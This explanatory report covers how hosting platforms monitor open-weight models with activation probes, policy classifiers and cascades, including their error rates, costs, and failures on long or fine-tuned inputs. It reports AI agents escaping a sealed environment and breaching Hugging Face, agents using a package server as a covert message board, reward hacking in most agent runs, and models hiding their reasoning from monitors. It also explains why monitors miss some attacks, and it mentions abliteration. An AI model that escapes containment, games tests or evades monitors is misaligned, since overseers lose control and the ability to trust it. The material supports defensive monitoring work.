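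### Ordinary training can weaken safeguards

A user who knows a model's parent can find out which tests exist, but the results may not apply to the derivative. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which harmless further training brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe as released. They say that pruning (removing some of the weights), merging and quantisation can also impair safety. FAR.AI's experiment with the largest Llama model, described earlier, showed that even training on only safe answers can weaken safeguards.

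The effects of training are hard to limit to one subject. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 programming examples and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the examples, their test had a better than even chance of detecting a change in those continuations. They used a very low learning rate, so each step changed the weights very little. The experiment did not measure safety, but it shows why a company can't assume that training a model on its own documents leaves the model's refusals unchanged.

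Further training can also make a model safer, as in Cognition's tests. A company can't tell from the training data alone whether the model has become more or less safe, so it has to test the finished model.

### An example: three copies of one model

Suppose a laboratory tests a model and publishes the hashes of its files. The model complies with 12 of 600 harmful requests, or 2%. With its safeguards removed, it solves 30% of a set of cyberattack tasks. A scan finds no backdoor. A host then makes a 4-bit copy of the model, and an insurance company pays the host to train that copy further on the company's claims letters.

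| Finding about the original | Host's 4-bit copy | Insurer's version |
|---|---|---|
| The files match the published hashes | No longer true. The host should publish new hashes. | No longer true. The insurer should record new hashes. |
| It complies with 2% of harmful requests | Plausible, but the host should repeat the test. | Unknown. The insurer needs a new test. |
| It solves 30% of cyberattack tasks without safeguards | Probably similar. A smaller test may be enough. | Probably similar, unless the new data taught related skills. |
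| A scan found no backdoor | The host should scan the new files. | The insurer should scan again and check its training data. |

The cyberattack result still describes what an attacker can do with the original, because those files remain available, and neither later copy can lower that risk. The refusal result is less likely to carry over, so the insurer should repeat that test with its own system prompt, in its customers' languages, and through the host's endpoint. Any activation probe made for the original also needs to be retested.

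The smaller the change the insurer wants to detect, the more requests the new test needs. With 600 harmful requests to each version, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 2% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% equally reliably would take about 3,800 requests to each. If a small test finds no significant difference, the insurer should check the range of differences compatible with the result before treating the two versions as equivalent.

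The insurer can use an equality test to check the host, by running its finished files on a trusted machine and comparing the answers with those from the host's endpoint. A clear difference would suggest that the host is running something else or has changed the settings. The same test would be pointless between the insurer's version and the original, since the training was supposed to change the model.

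## How does a monitor inside a hosting platform work?

Suppose an employee asks a company's coding agent why a login page is slow. The agent uses Kimi K3, which runs on a host's machines. The company's software sends the host a request containing standing instructions, the employee's question and a list of tools the model may use. The host splits this text into tokens and feeds them through the model, which writes its answer one token at a time. The answer may be a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file. The company's software then opens the file and sends the contents to the host in a new request. A long task can involve hundreds of these exchanges.

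The host can check the traffic at four points.

| Check on | What the monitor reads | What the host can do in time | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The text of the request, before the model runs | Refuse the request | Harmful requests that sound harmless |
| The activations | The numbers the model computes as it reads and writes | Refuse the request or stop the answer partway | Behaviour that nobody has built a probe for |
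| The output | The text of the answer | Hold back the answer | Harm that shows only over several answers |
| An agent's actions | Tool calls and their results, over many requests | Hold back the next tool call | What the agent's software does outside the host's machines |

Developers of closed models run their monitors at different points. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, Google DeepMind's probes check only inputs, while Anthropic's check each input together with the answer. A monitor that reads only the input can act before the model writes anything, but it can only predict what the answer will contain.

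Checking output before the user sees it is difficult because most chat applications show the answer while the model is still writing it. If the host waits to check the complete answer before showing it, the user has to wait too. If the host checks afterwards, the user may already have read something harmful, and the host has to hold the text until the check is finished. Any promise of zero data retention has to allow for this.

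With agents, a monitor needs to follow the whole task. Opening a password file and sending data to an outside address may each be routine, but together they could be theft. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's own agents, from activation probes to a human response. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the system, a reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can then read the full history and run code in a sealed environment. For sensitive work, OpenAI also compares the transcript with network records. A host could copy most of this, but when an agent runs on a customer's computers, the customer has the network records.

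OpenAI replayed the July break-in at Hugging Face with the new system running. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sealed environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an attack it already knew about. In July, OpenAI hadn't switched on its misalignment monitors for the evaluation in which the attack began, so even perfect monitors would have missed it.

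### Text classifiers that apply a written policy

A text classifier can check prompts, answers and tool calls without access to activations. Traditional classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Because the classifier infers the rules from these examples, a host has to retrain it to change a rule.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and the text to check as input, then reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A host's policy might allow explanations of a published software flaw but forbid working attack code for it. If the host later decides to allow such code for approved security teams, it only has to edit the policy.

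Hosts can easily share policies because a policy is just text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers a ready-made set, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with ROOST, explains how to write new ones.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports how accurately models applied several policies at once, counting a case as correct only if the model's verdict was right under all of them. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard got 46.3% of cases right and the smaller one 43.6%. Ordinary gpt-oss-120b got 32.5%, and OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, got 52.2%. These scores are lower than the accuracy on any single policy would be. For example, if each case involved five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right only 47% of the time.

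A reviewer can read the model's reasoning as well as its verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content and may not reflect the policy the model was given, so the reviewer should check a flagged exchange directly against the policy.

Text from strangers can also contain instructions aimed at the monitor. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make gpt-oss-safeguard break a rule in its standing instructions. The larger version resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both somewhat worse than the ordinary gpt-oss models of the same size. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, but the model is meant for classifying text, where the rates could be different. A host would still be wise to run a similar test before relying on the model.

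The largest drawback is probably cost. OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and expensive to run on everything, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In its own services, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find text about subjects such as biology or self-harm, and has Safety Reasoner review only that text. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches. Hosts that compete on price would find it hard to devote that much computing to monitoring.

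### How a probe scores one token

An activation probe is much cheaper because it uses numbers that the model has already computed. At token t, a chosen layer produces an activation vector hₜ, a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe has a list w with one weight for each of those numbers, and a constant b. Its score is

pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The dot product w · hₜ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

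Suppose a layer had only three activations, with h = (1.5, 0.2, 0.4), w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. The dot product is 3.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 3, and adding b gives 2. σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe would score this token as very likely to show the behaviour.

Geometrically, the probe measures how far the activations point along the direction w. This works only if the model represents the behaviour along roughly one direction, which is often true but not guaranteed.

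To learn w and b, researchers collect texts with the behaviour (y = 1) and without it (y = 0), run them through the model and record the activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard approach, logistic regression on the activations of one layer. It searches for the w and b that minimise the loss

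L = −Σ [y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

The loss is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. For a single example, one step of training changes the weights by

w ← w − η(p − y)h

and changes b by −η(p − y), where η is a small step size. If the token above came from a harmful text, p − y is −0.12, so w moves slightly towards h and the probe would score that token a little higher next time. If the text was harmless, p − y is 0.88, and w moves further in the opposite direction. The language model's own weights stay fixed, which makes the training quick.

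A simpler method computes the direction w as the average activations for texts with the behaviour minus the average for texts without it. Goodfire used this method, with simple artificial code examples, to find a signal of reward hacking inside models.

### From tokens to a whole conversation

The host needs one decision about an exchange that may be thousands of tokens long. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compares six ways to combine the token scores. The methods combine the raw scores, zₜ = w · hₜ, and then apply the sigmoid to the result.

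Imagine a 1,000-token answer in which 20 consecutive tokens near the middle explain how to make a bomb. The raw score is 4 on those tokens and −3 on all the others.

| Method | Combined raw score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −2.86 | 0.05 |
| Last token only | −3 | 0.05 |
| Highest single token | 4 | 0.98 |
| Highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens | 0.5 | 0.62 |

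If a monitor averages its scores across all the tokens in an answer, it can miss a short dangerous passage. Using the highest token score instead catches the passage, but a single stray word in a harmless answer could also trigger an alarm.

An attention probe learns which tokens to take seriously. It has two lists of weights. One, θ_q, determines how much each token counts, and the other, θ_v, gives the token's score:

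z = Σ αₜ(θ_v · hₜ), where αₜ = exp(θ_q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(θ_q · hₛ)

The values of αₜ add up to 1. If the 20 tokens about the bomb together received 90% of the weight, the combined score would be 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.3, and the final score would be 0.96.

The host then compares the final score with a threshold. For a false-positive rate of 1%, it sets the threshold so that only 1% of harmless examples score above it. A lower threshold would catch more harmful exchanges but also flag more harmless ones.

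### How well do probes handle unfamiliar text?

McKenzie and colleagues fitted their probes to Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, in which the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. A question about chest pain is high-stakes but legitimate, so such a probe can't identify misuse by itself. A host could use it to choose which conversations to examine more closely.

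All the training examples were artificial. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too much on certain telltale words. The researchers instead had it invent situations, then write messages about them in various tones, lengths and languages. They also removed ambiguous examples and ones that a simple word-counting program could easily classify.

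The main test used about 6,500 examples from six other datasets, which included medical records, mental health posts, tool use and hostile prompts. Half of the examples were high-stakes. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes example scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Language models with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well when used as monitors.

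At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%. A probe can rank conversations well overall and still miss most of the high-stakes ones when the host allows very few false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither kind of monitor is accurate enough at this rate to be used alone when a false alarm directly affects a user. They see probes as a first filter, where a false alarm only triggers another check.

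Individual words caused some of the errors. One probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but changed its rating when the researchers removed the word "emergency". The probe could also wrongly rate a message as low-stakes if the message mentioned "responsible money laundering" or placed a harmful request after a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

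These results probably make the monitors look somewhat better than they are. GPT-4o labelled both the training examples and the test data, and people who checked samples mostly agreed with its labels. The researchers discarded cases it marked as unclear, but a real host would have to handle those. One of the seven researchers is also affiliated with Goodfire, which sells probes, but the code and data are public, so others can repeat the work.

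A host could improve on these figures with examples from its own service. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the same source as a test dataset made the probes noticeably better, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model. To do the same, a host would have to label some of its customers' conversations, if its privacy terms permit it.

### Why are probes so cheap?

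McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, compared with about 16 billion (a million times as many) for an outside monitor with 8 billion parameters and about 140 billion for a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. An outside monitor has to process the entire conversation with all its weights, whereas the probe does only a little arithmetic on activations the host has already computed.

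The probe saves compute only if the activations are already available. To use it on text from a closed model, for example, someone would first have to run that text through Llama-3.3-70B.

### What the host has to change

Serving software normally discards activations once the model has used them. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the firm modified SGLang, an open-source serving program, to save activations from Kimi K2 Thinking. To work faster, SGLang joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, splits long prompts into chunks and spreads the model across eight graphics processors, so Goodfire had to add records of which activations belonged to which text. A live monitor needs the same records, because a mistake could attach one customer's alarm to another's account.

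Moving activations off the graphics processors can also slow the service. Goodfire first copied them to a spare area of the processors' memory, so the model could keep running while a separate process moved them out. Goodfire saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. A live monitor can avoid most of this data transfer and storage by computing the score on the graphics processor and keeping only that score, which takes a few bytes.

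Goodfire was collecting research data and saved activations only while the model read finished text. A live monitor that checks answers also has to work while the model writes. At that stage, servers rely more on prerecorded sequences of operations to save time, and Goodfire's version of SGLang did not support these. A host would therefore have to adapt the research software before using it for live monitoring.

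The host also has to fit a probe to each model. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations at each point a probe reads, and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so a list of probe weights for one is the wrong length for the other. Even if the lengths matched, the same position could represent unrelated things in two separately trained models. A probe fitted to one model may still work on a model derived from it, but the host has to test it.

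The labelled examples are the most useful part to share because hosts can reuse them with new models. A host can run them through a new model, try several layers and fit a probe to the best one. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 this way, and once they had stored the activations, training a probe took at most two hours on one graphics processor. Hosts that also share finished probes should specify the model files, layer, prompt template and threshold for each one.

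### Goodfire's monitors on Baseten

Such a monitor can look for reward hacking, for example. In research from September 2026, the month before its monitors went live on Baseten, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common tests for agents. Its examples include copying remembered solutions after being told to solve the problem independently, and reasoning about hidden tests. Reasoning about hidden tests is not always cheating, so the rates depend on how broadly one defines reward hacking.

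To check what the internal signal meant, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One described computer makers who design machines to do well in speed tests. Another described an AI system that hid information in an image so it could use it later. Neither text resembles the simple code examples that Goodfire had used to find the signal. This is good evidence that the signal represents something like cheating in general rather than a quirk of those examples.

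Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed. This may be a bigger advantage than low cost. McKenzie and colleagues left open whether activations can reveal dangerous states that no text monitor could detect. Goodfire's result suggests that activations can reveal some dangerous states that existing text monitors miss, though a better text monitor might find them too.

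Goodfire suggests responding to an alarm by pausing the run before the model completes the cheat, and by finding faulty or impossible tasks that encourage cheating so developers can fix them. A customer could also ask a person to check the work. In the slow login page example, this would help if the agent altered the speed test and reported that it had fixed the page. It wouldn't help if the customer had asked the model to break into someone else's login page, because the model could do that without cheating.

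Reports of the October launch, which included a test on Kimi K3, give two pairs of results. One is 94% detected with 8.7% false positives, and the other is 93% detected with 5.5% false positives. One probe could produce both pairs at different thresholds, because raising the threshold lowers both rates. The pairs could also come from different behaviours or different test data, and comparing them would then be misleading. If they describe one probe, most hosts would prefer the second setting, because it would produce 32,000 fewer false alarms per million harmless exchanges and miss only one more in every 100 harmful exchanges.

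### What does a cascade cost?

Monitoring a million exchanges reportedly costs $185 with probes, $5,420 with a cheap external monitor and about $200,000 with a premium one. The cheap monitor therefore costs about 29 times as much as the probes, and the premium one about 1,100 times as much. These savings are much smaller than the million-fold saving McKenzie and colleagues calculated, presumably because running a service involves more than the probe's arithmetic.

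Most of the value of a cheap probe comes from using it to decide which exchanges a better monitor should read. The cost of a two-stage cascade is

C = c_probe + f × c_review

where c_probe is the cost of running the probe on everything, f is the share of exchanges it flags, and c_review is what it would cost to review everything. If almost all traffic is harmless, f is close to the false-positive rate. With a rate of 5.5%, premium review of the flagged exchanges would cost 0.055 × $200,000, or $11,000. Even the cheap monitor would cost $298. The $185 can't include either, so it must cover the probes alone, unless they flag a much smaller share of real traffic than of the harmless test cases.

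| Arrangement | Cost per million exchanges |
|---|---|
| Probes only | $185 |
| Probes, then the cheap monitor on 5.5% | $483 |
| Probes, then the cheap monitor on 5.5%, then the premium monitor on a tenth of those | $1,583 |
| Cheap monitor on everything | $5,420 |
| Probes, then the premium monitor on 5.5% | $11,185 |
| Premium monitor on everything | $200,000 |

Adding premium review to the probes costs about twice as much as running the cheap monitor on everything, and would cost less only if the probes flagged fewer than about 2.6% of exchanges. Baseten handles a billion requests a day. If each cost as much to check as one of these exchanges, the probes would cost $185,000 a day and premium review of every request would cost $200 million a day.

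Review also costs more if the behaviour is common. Suppose half of all exchanges involved reward hacking, the lower end of what Goodfire found in its tests of agents. A probe with 93% detection and 5.5% false positives would flag about 49% of exchanges, and premium review would cost around $98,500 per million exchanges. A host could review only the highest-scoring exchanges, or ask the customer to fix the task that causes the cheating.

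Each stage can also lose real cases. If a probe catches 93% of harmful exchanges and the reviewer confirms 90% of those, the cascade catches 84%. In return, the reviewer removes many false alarms. If it wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless exchanges that reach it, the overall false-positive rate falls from 5.5% to 0.11%. (The reviewer's rates are invented for illustration.)

McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the exchanges with scores closest to the median for review, where the probe was least certain, and averaged the probe's score with the reviewer's. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model as the reviewer, checking 40% of cases worked as well as using that model on all of them. Half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between high-stakes and other cases. In ordinary traffic, far fewer exchanges are harmful and the median exchange is plainly harmless,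 so a host would do better to review exchanges that score near or above its threshold.

A host that reviewed only flagged exchanges would not learn what its probes miss. Diario TI reports that OpenAI sends its reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic its probes don't flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. A host doing the same with the premium monitor would review another 47,250 exchanges per million, for about $9,450. Each harmful exchange found in that sample would represent roughly 20 that the probes had missed.

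## How often do these monitors err, and when do they stop working?

In one of the two results reported for Goodfire's probes on Baseten, the monitor detected 93% of malicious sessions and wrongly flagged 5.5% of harmless ones. Suppose a host runs a monitor with these error rates on 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are malicious. It would catch 930 of the malicious sessions and miss 70. It would also flag 54,945 of the 999,000 harmless sessions. About 1.7% of the flags would be correct, so a reviewer would see about 59 false alarms for every real case.

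The share of flags that are right is the monitor's precision:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of sessions that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. When π is small, precision depends far more on f than on d. In this example, a perfect detection rate would raise precision only from 1.7% to 1.8%. Cutting the false-positive rate by 90%, with the detection rate unchanged, would raise it to 14.5%.

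A host therefore can't block everything such a monitor flags, because almost everyone it blocked would be an innocent customer. It can instead send the flagged sessions to a second reviewer. The hypothetical reviewer from the earlier cascade example confirms 90% of the malicious sessions it sees and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. Here it would confirm 837 malicious sessions and 1,099 harmless ones, so about 43% of the remaining flags would be right. The two stages together would miss 163 malicious sessions, compared with 70 for the first monitor alone.

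The same monitor and reviewer do much worse when the harm is rarer:

| Malicious sessions per million | Flags from the monitor | Share that are right | Flags left after review | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63,750 | 14.6% | 9,459 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 55,875 | 1.7% | 1,936 | 43% |
| 100 | 55,088 | 0.17% | 1,184 | 7% |
| 10 | 55,009 | 0.02% | 1,108 | 0.8% |

Attempts to build a biological weapon presumably belong near the bottom of this table, if not below it. If ten sessions per million are malicious and the monitor detects 93% of them, half of its flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged about one harmless session in 107,500. By the 3/n rule, testers would need to run more than 320,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms to show a false-alarm rate that low. They would also have very few real cases for testing detection.

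The reviewer may wrongly confirm more than the assumed 2% of harmless sessions. The harmless sessions it receives are those the probe flagged as suspicious, and many will involve legitimate security work. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 10% of them, precision in the original example would fall from 43% to 13%.

A host can do better by looking at accounts instead of single sessions. If the monitor's errors were independent, it would flag an attacker in about 19 of 20 sessions and an ordinary customer in about one. But the errors aren't independent, because a security consultant who sets off the monitor once will probably set it off again. The host also has to record flags for each account, and its privacy terms have to allow this.

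### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Error rates also depend on what customers send. The most detailed public evidence comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and check only the user's input, not the model's answers.

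The researchers chose cyberattacks partly because the subject is difficult. A request to find a flaw in code may come from an attacker or from the person who has to fix it, and either way it resembles ordinary programming requests, which are far more common.

Most of the probes were trained on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short single requests. The probes were then tested on material that differed from the training data, including very long prompts and conversations that became malicious over several turns. The long prompts surrounded a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

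Two standard probe designs missed most of the attacks in the long prompts. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. An attention probe missed 10% and 88%, respectively.

The earlier bomb-making example shows how the attention probe can fail on long prompts. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the 20 harmful tokens received 90% of the weight, so each counted 441 times as much as an ordinary token, and the final score was 0.96. If the same 20 tokens appear in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, each still counts 441 times as much, but together they receive only about 1% of the weight. The final score falls to 0.05, and the monitor misses the attack.

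Kramár and colleagues tried several designs that don't dilute the signal in this way. The simplest, MultiMax, takes the highest score instead of a weighted average:

z = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation vector of token j after a small neural network has processed it. Each head h is a separate detector with its own weights vₕ. The probe adds up each head's highest token score, so a harmful passage counts equally in short and long prompts.

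However, a longer prompt also contains more harmless tokens that could happen to score highly. One version of MultiMax missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, which would make it useless to a host whose customers submit large codebases.

The researchers selected a compromise design for further work. It computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest one. They also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, try about 2,500 designs. It arrived at variations on MultiMax by itself, and the best of them performed about as well as the selected probe.

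| Monitor | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
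| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a monitor | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Language models used as monitors can have the same weakness. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks.

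The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. The paper's headline error is only 2.6%, partly because the formula counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting suits a company with a vast number of harmless users. The separate rates for false alarms and missed attacks are more useful to a host that wants to know how many attackers would get through.

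At these rates, if 1,000 short attacks were among a million otherwise ordinary coding prompts, the selected probe would catch about 914 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so nearly 12% of its flags would be right. If the harmless prompts were all security questions, it would raise about 67,000 false alarms, and only 1.3% of its flags would be right. A host that serves security companies therefore needs to measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic.

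Cascades did best. In the version tested, the probe decides the clear cases at both ends of its scale and sends the rest to a language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash more prompts eventually increased the error, which suggests that the probe was right about some cases that Flash got wrong. The uncertainty ranges overlap, though, so a larger test could change the ranking of the best methods.

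None of these methods substantially reduced the success of attackers who adapt their requests to get past the monitor.

Google drew on the study when it put probes into the public versions of Gemini. Other hosts may learn more from the failure on long prompts than from the final scores. When the researchers tested probes on the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B, using the same kind of text in training and testing, the ordinary attention probe did as well as the new designs. A host that tested its probe only on text like the training examples would have no warning of the failure.

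### A perfect score for the wrong reason

A probe can also fail because it has learned to detect something that merely accompanies the behaviour. In 2026 an independent researcher trained a probe to detect whether a model believed someone was monitoring it. The probe separated the two kinds of test conversation perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When the researcher removed a single tag from the prompts, the AUROC dropped to 0.50, no better than guessing. Removing a random piece of text of the same length made hardly any difference, so the probe had been detecting the tag.

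This is one person's audit of one probe, but the result didn't depend on an AI grader, and the test is easy to repeat. Hosts could test a cyberattack probe the same way, by removing or replacing the words that appear most often in its harmful training examples. McKenzie and colleagues found a milder case of this problem when deleting the word "emergency" changed how their probe classified a food delivery.

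A second check compares the probe with a crude program that uses only simple statistics about the text, such as its length and the words in it. If both score equally well, the probe may be using only those statistics. The researcher also audited a known direction in a model's activations that is associated with refusing requests. This direction separated harmful from harmless prompts that shared trigger words with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for the text statistics.

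The third check changes the model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. When the researcher removed the refusal direction, the model's refusal rate fell from 79% to 47%. Removing a random direction changed the rate by about two percentage points. This is good evidence that the refusal direction helps produce refusals.

A monitor doesn't strictly need to pass that last check, because a probe could be useful even if it detects a reliable side effect of cheating rather than a cause. But the host needs some reason to think the side effect and the cheating will keep occurring together, particularly when customers change their prompts or train the model further. Goodfire has some evidence of this for its reward-hacking signal, which also activated on texts that looked nothing like its training examples.

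### What happens when a customer fine-tunes the model?

Many of a host's customers will run derivatives. Kramár et al. and McKenzie et al. each tested their probes on the model that supplied the training activations, so neither study's error rates can be assumed to hold once that model is trained further.

The three-weight probe in the earlier example gave a final score of 0.88 to the activations (1.5, 0.2, 0.4). Suppose those activations came from a harmful passage. A customer then fine-tunes the model, and the same passage now produces (0.9, 0.5, 0.4), which lowers the score to 0.62. If the host's threshold is 0.8, the monitor no longer flags the passage, although neither the text nor the probe has changed.

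How serious this is depends on how the scores move. As a rough illustration, assume that the raw scores of harmless and harmful sessions follow bell curves of equal width. If a monitor detects 93% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 5.5% of harmless ones, the centres of the two curves are about 3.1 standard deviations apart.

| Effect of fine-tuning on the scores | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
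|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 5.5% |
| All scores rise by half a standard deviation | 98% | 13.6% |
| All scores fall by half a standard deviation | 84% | 1.8% |
| The gap shrinks by a third, and the host resets the threshold | 67% | 5.5% |

If the probe's scores all rise or fall by the same amount, the host can correct for it by moving the threshold. If the gap between the scores for attacks and harmless inputs has shrunk, the host can choose between more missed attacks and more false alarms, but no threshold will restore both original rates. The host then has to refit the probe, and perhaps choose another layer.

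Light training on a narrow subject usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a probe may stay almost as accurate as before. But the effects can spread beyond that subject. Gao and colleagues found that training on programming examples changed how a model continued Wikipedia articles. The risk to a probe's accuracy is probably greater with an abliterated model, a derivative whose weights someone has edited to remove its tendency to refuse. A probe that relied partly on the internal signal for refusal could lose some accuracy on these copies, which are the ones a host most needs to monitor.

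To recalibrate a probe, the host needs to run labelled examples through the derivative and record the scores. About 2,000 harmless sessions are enough to measure a false-positive rate near 5.5% to within one percentage point. Measuring a detection rate near 93% to within three points takes about 280 harmful sessions. Measuring a much lower false-positive rate, near 0.1%, to within 0.05 points would take about 15,000 harmless sessions.

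The harmless examples should resemble the customer's own traffic. An insurer's claims letters may describe burglaries, poisonings and arson, which hardly ever appear in a general test set. If the insurer doesn't want the host to store its prompts, the host can compute the scores as requests arrive and keep only a count of how many fall in each range. As long as nearly all the traffic is harmless, the host can use these counts to set the threshold. They can't show whether the probe still detects attacks, so the host also needs a set of harmful examples to run through every derivative.

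If platforms shared such a set, a host could refit its probe automatically whenever a customer uploads new weights. It should report the error rates for that derivative instead of repeating the original model's.

### How layered monitors have performed on real incidents

A weak probe can still be useful alongside other checks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card reports that its layered safeguards, in which probes trigger a closer check, catch 94.8% of harmful biology content and 81.6% of harmful cybersecurity content. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic's cascade for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also did well against testers trying to break it.

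There is less evidence about monitors that look for misbehaviour by the model itself. In OpenAI's replay of the July break-in, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In the actual incident, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the public internet from 8 July and the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July. By then, the agents had compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI believes the earlier alert would have given its staff time to intervene, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

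A live case from September is better evidence, because OpenAI didn't know in advance what the monitors had to find. A model in training used a fault in the network's address system to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports.

Even if these were two independent, randomly chosen trials, two successes would be compatible with any detection rate above about 22%. They also can't show how many false alarms the system raises, and they reveal little about activation probes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI's most advanced training runs skip the probes and go straight to a reviewing model, so the probes may have played no part in the September alert.

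An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, before the break-in, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents using a package server as an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take the server offline, but cyber evaluations resumed two days later.

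OpenAI has since set a stricter rule for the most serious alerts. It expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). A developer can do this with its own training runs, but a host that paused a paying customer's service on the same terms would need a very low rate of false alarms. The first stage of a cascade can't achieve a rate that low by itself.

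The rest of the cascade is expensive. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it monitored, though the figure varied widely between tasks. A host with thin margins might accept a cheaper system, but it couldn't rely on OpenAI's results as evidence for that system.

Anthropic's interpretability team thinks it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

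The team worries that reading a model's answers and written reasoning, the alternative to activation probes, may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If open-weight models follow the same trend, hosts that rely on reading a model's reasoning will miss more, and the errors of activation probes will matter more.

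## How much use lies beyond the platforms' reach?

Someone can avoid monitoring by using a host that has none or by running the model on their own machine. Nobody has measured how misuse divides between these routes, but figures exist for how many models have lost their safeguards and how many people run models themselves.

### Models that no longer refuse

Anyone with a model's weights can remove most of its refusals by training it further or by editing the weights. A model edited this way is called "abliterated."

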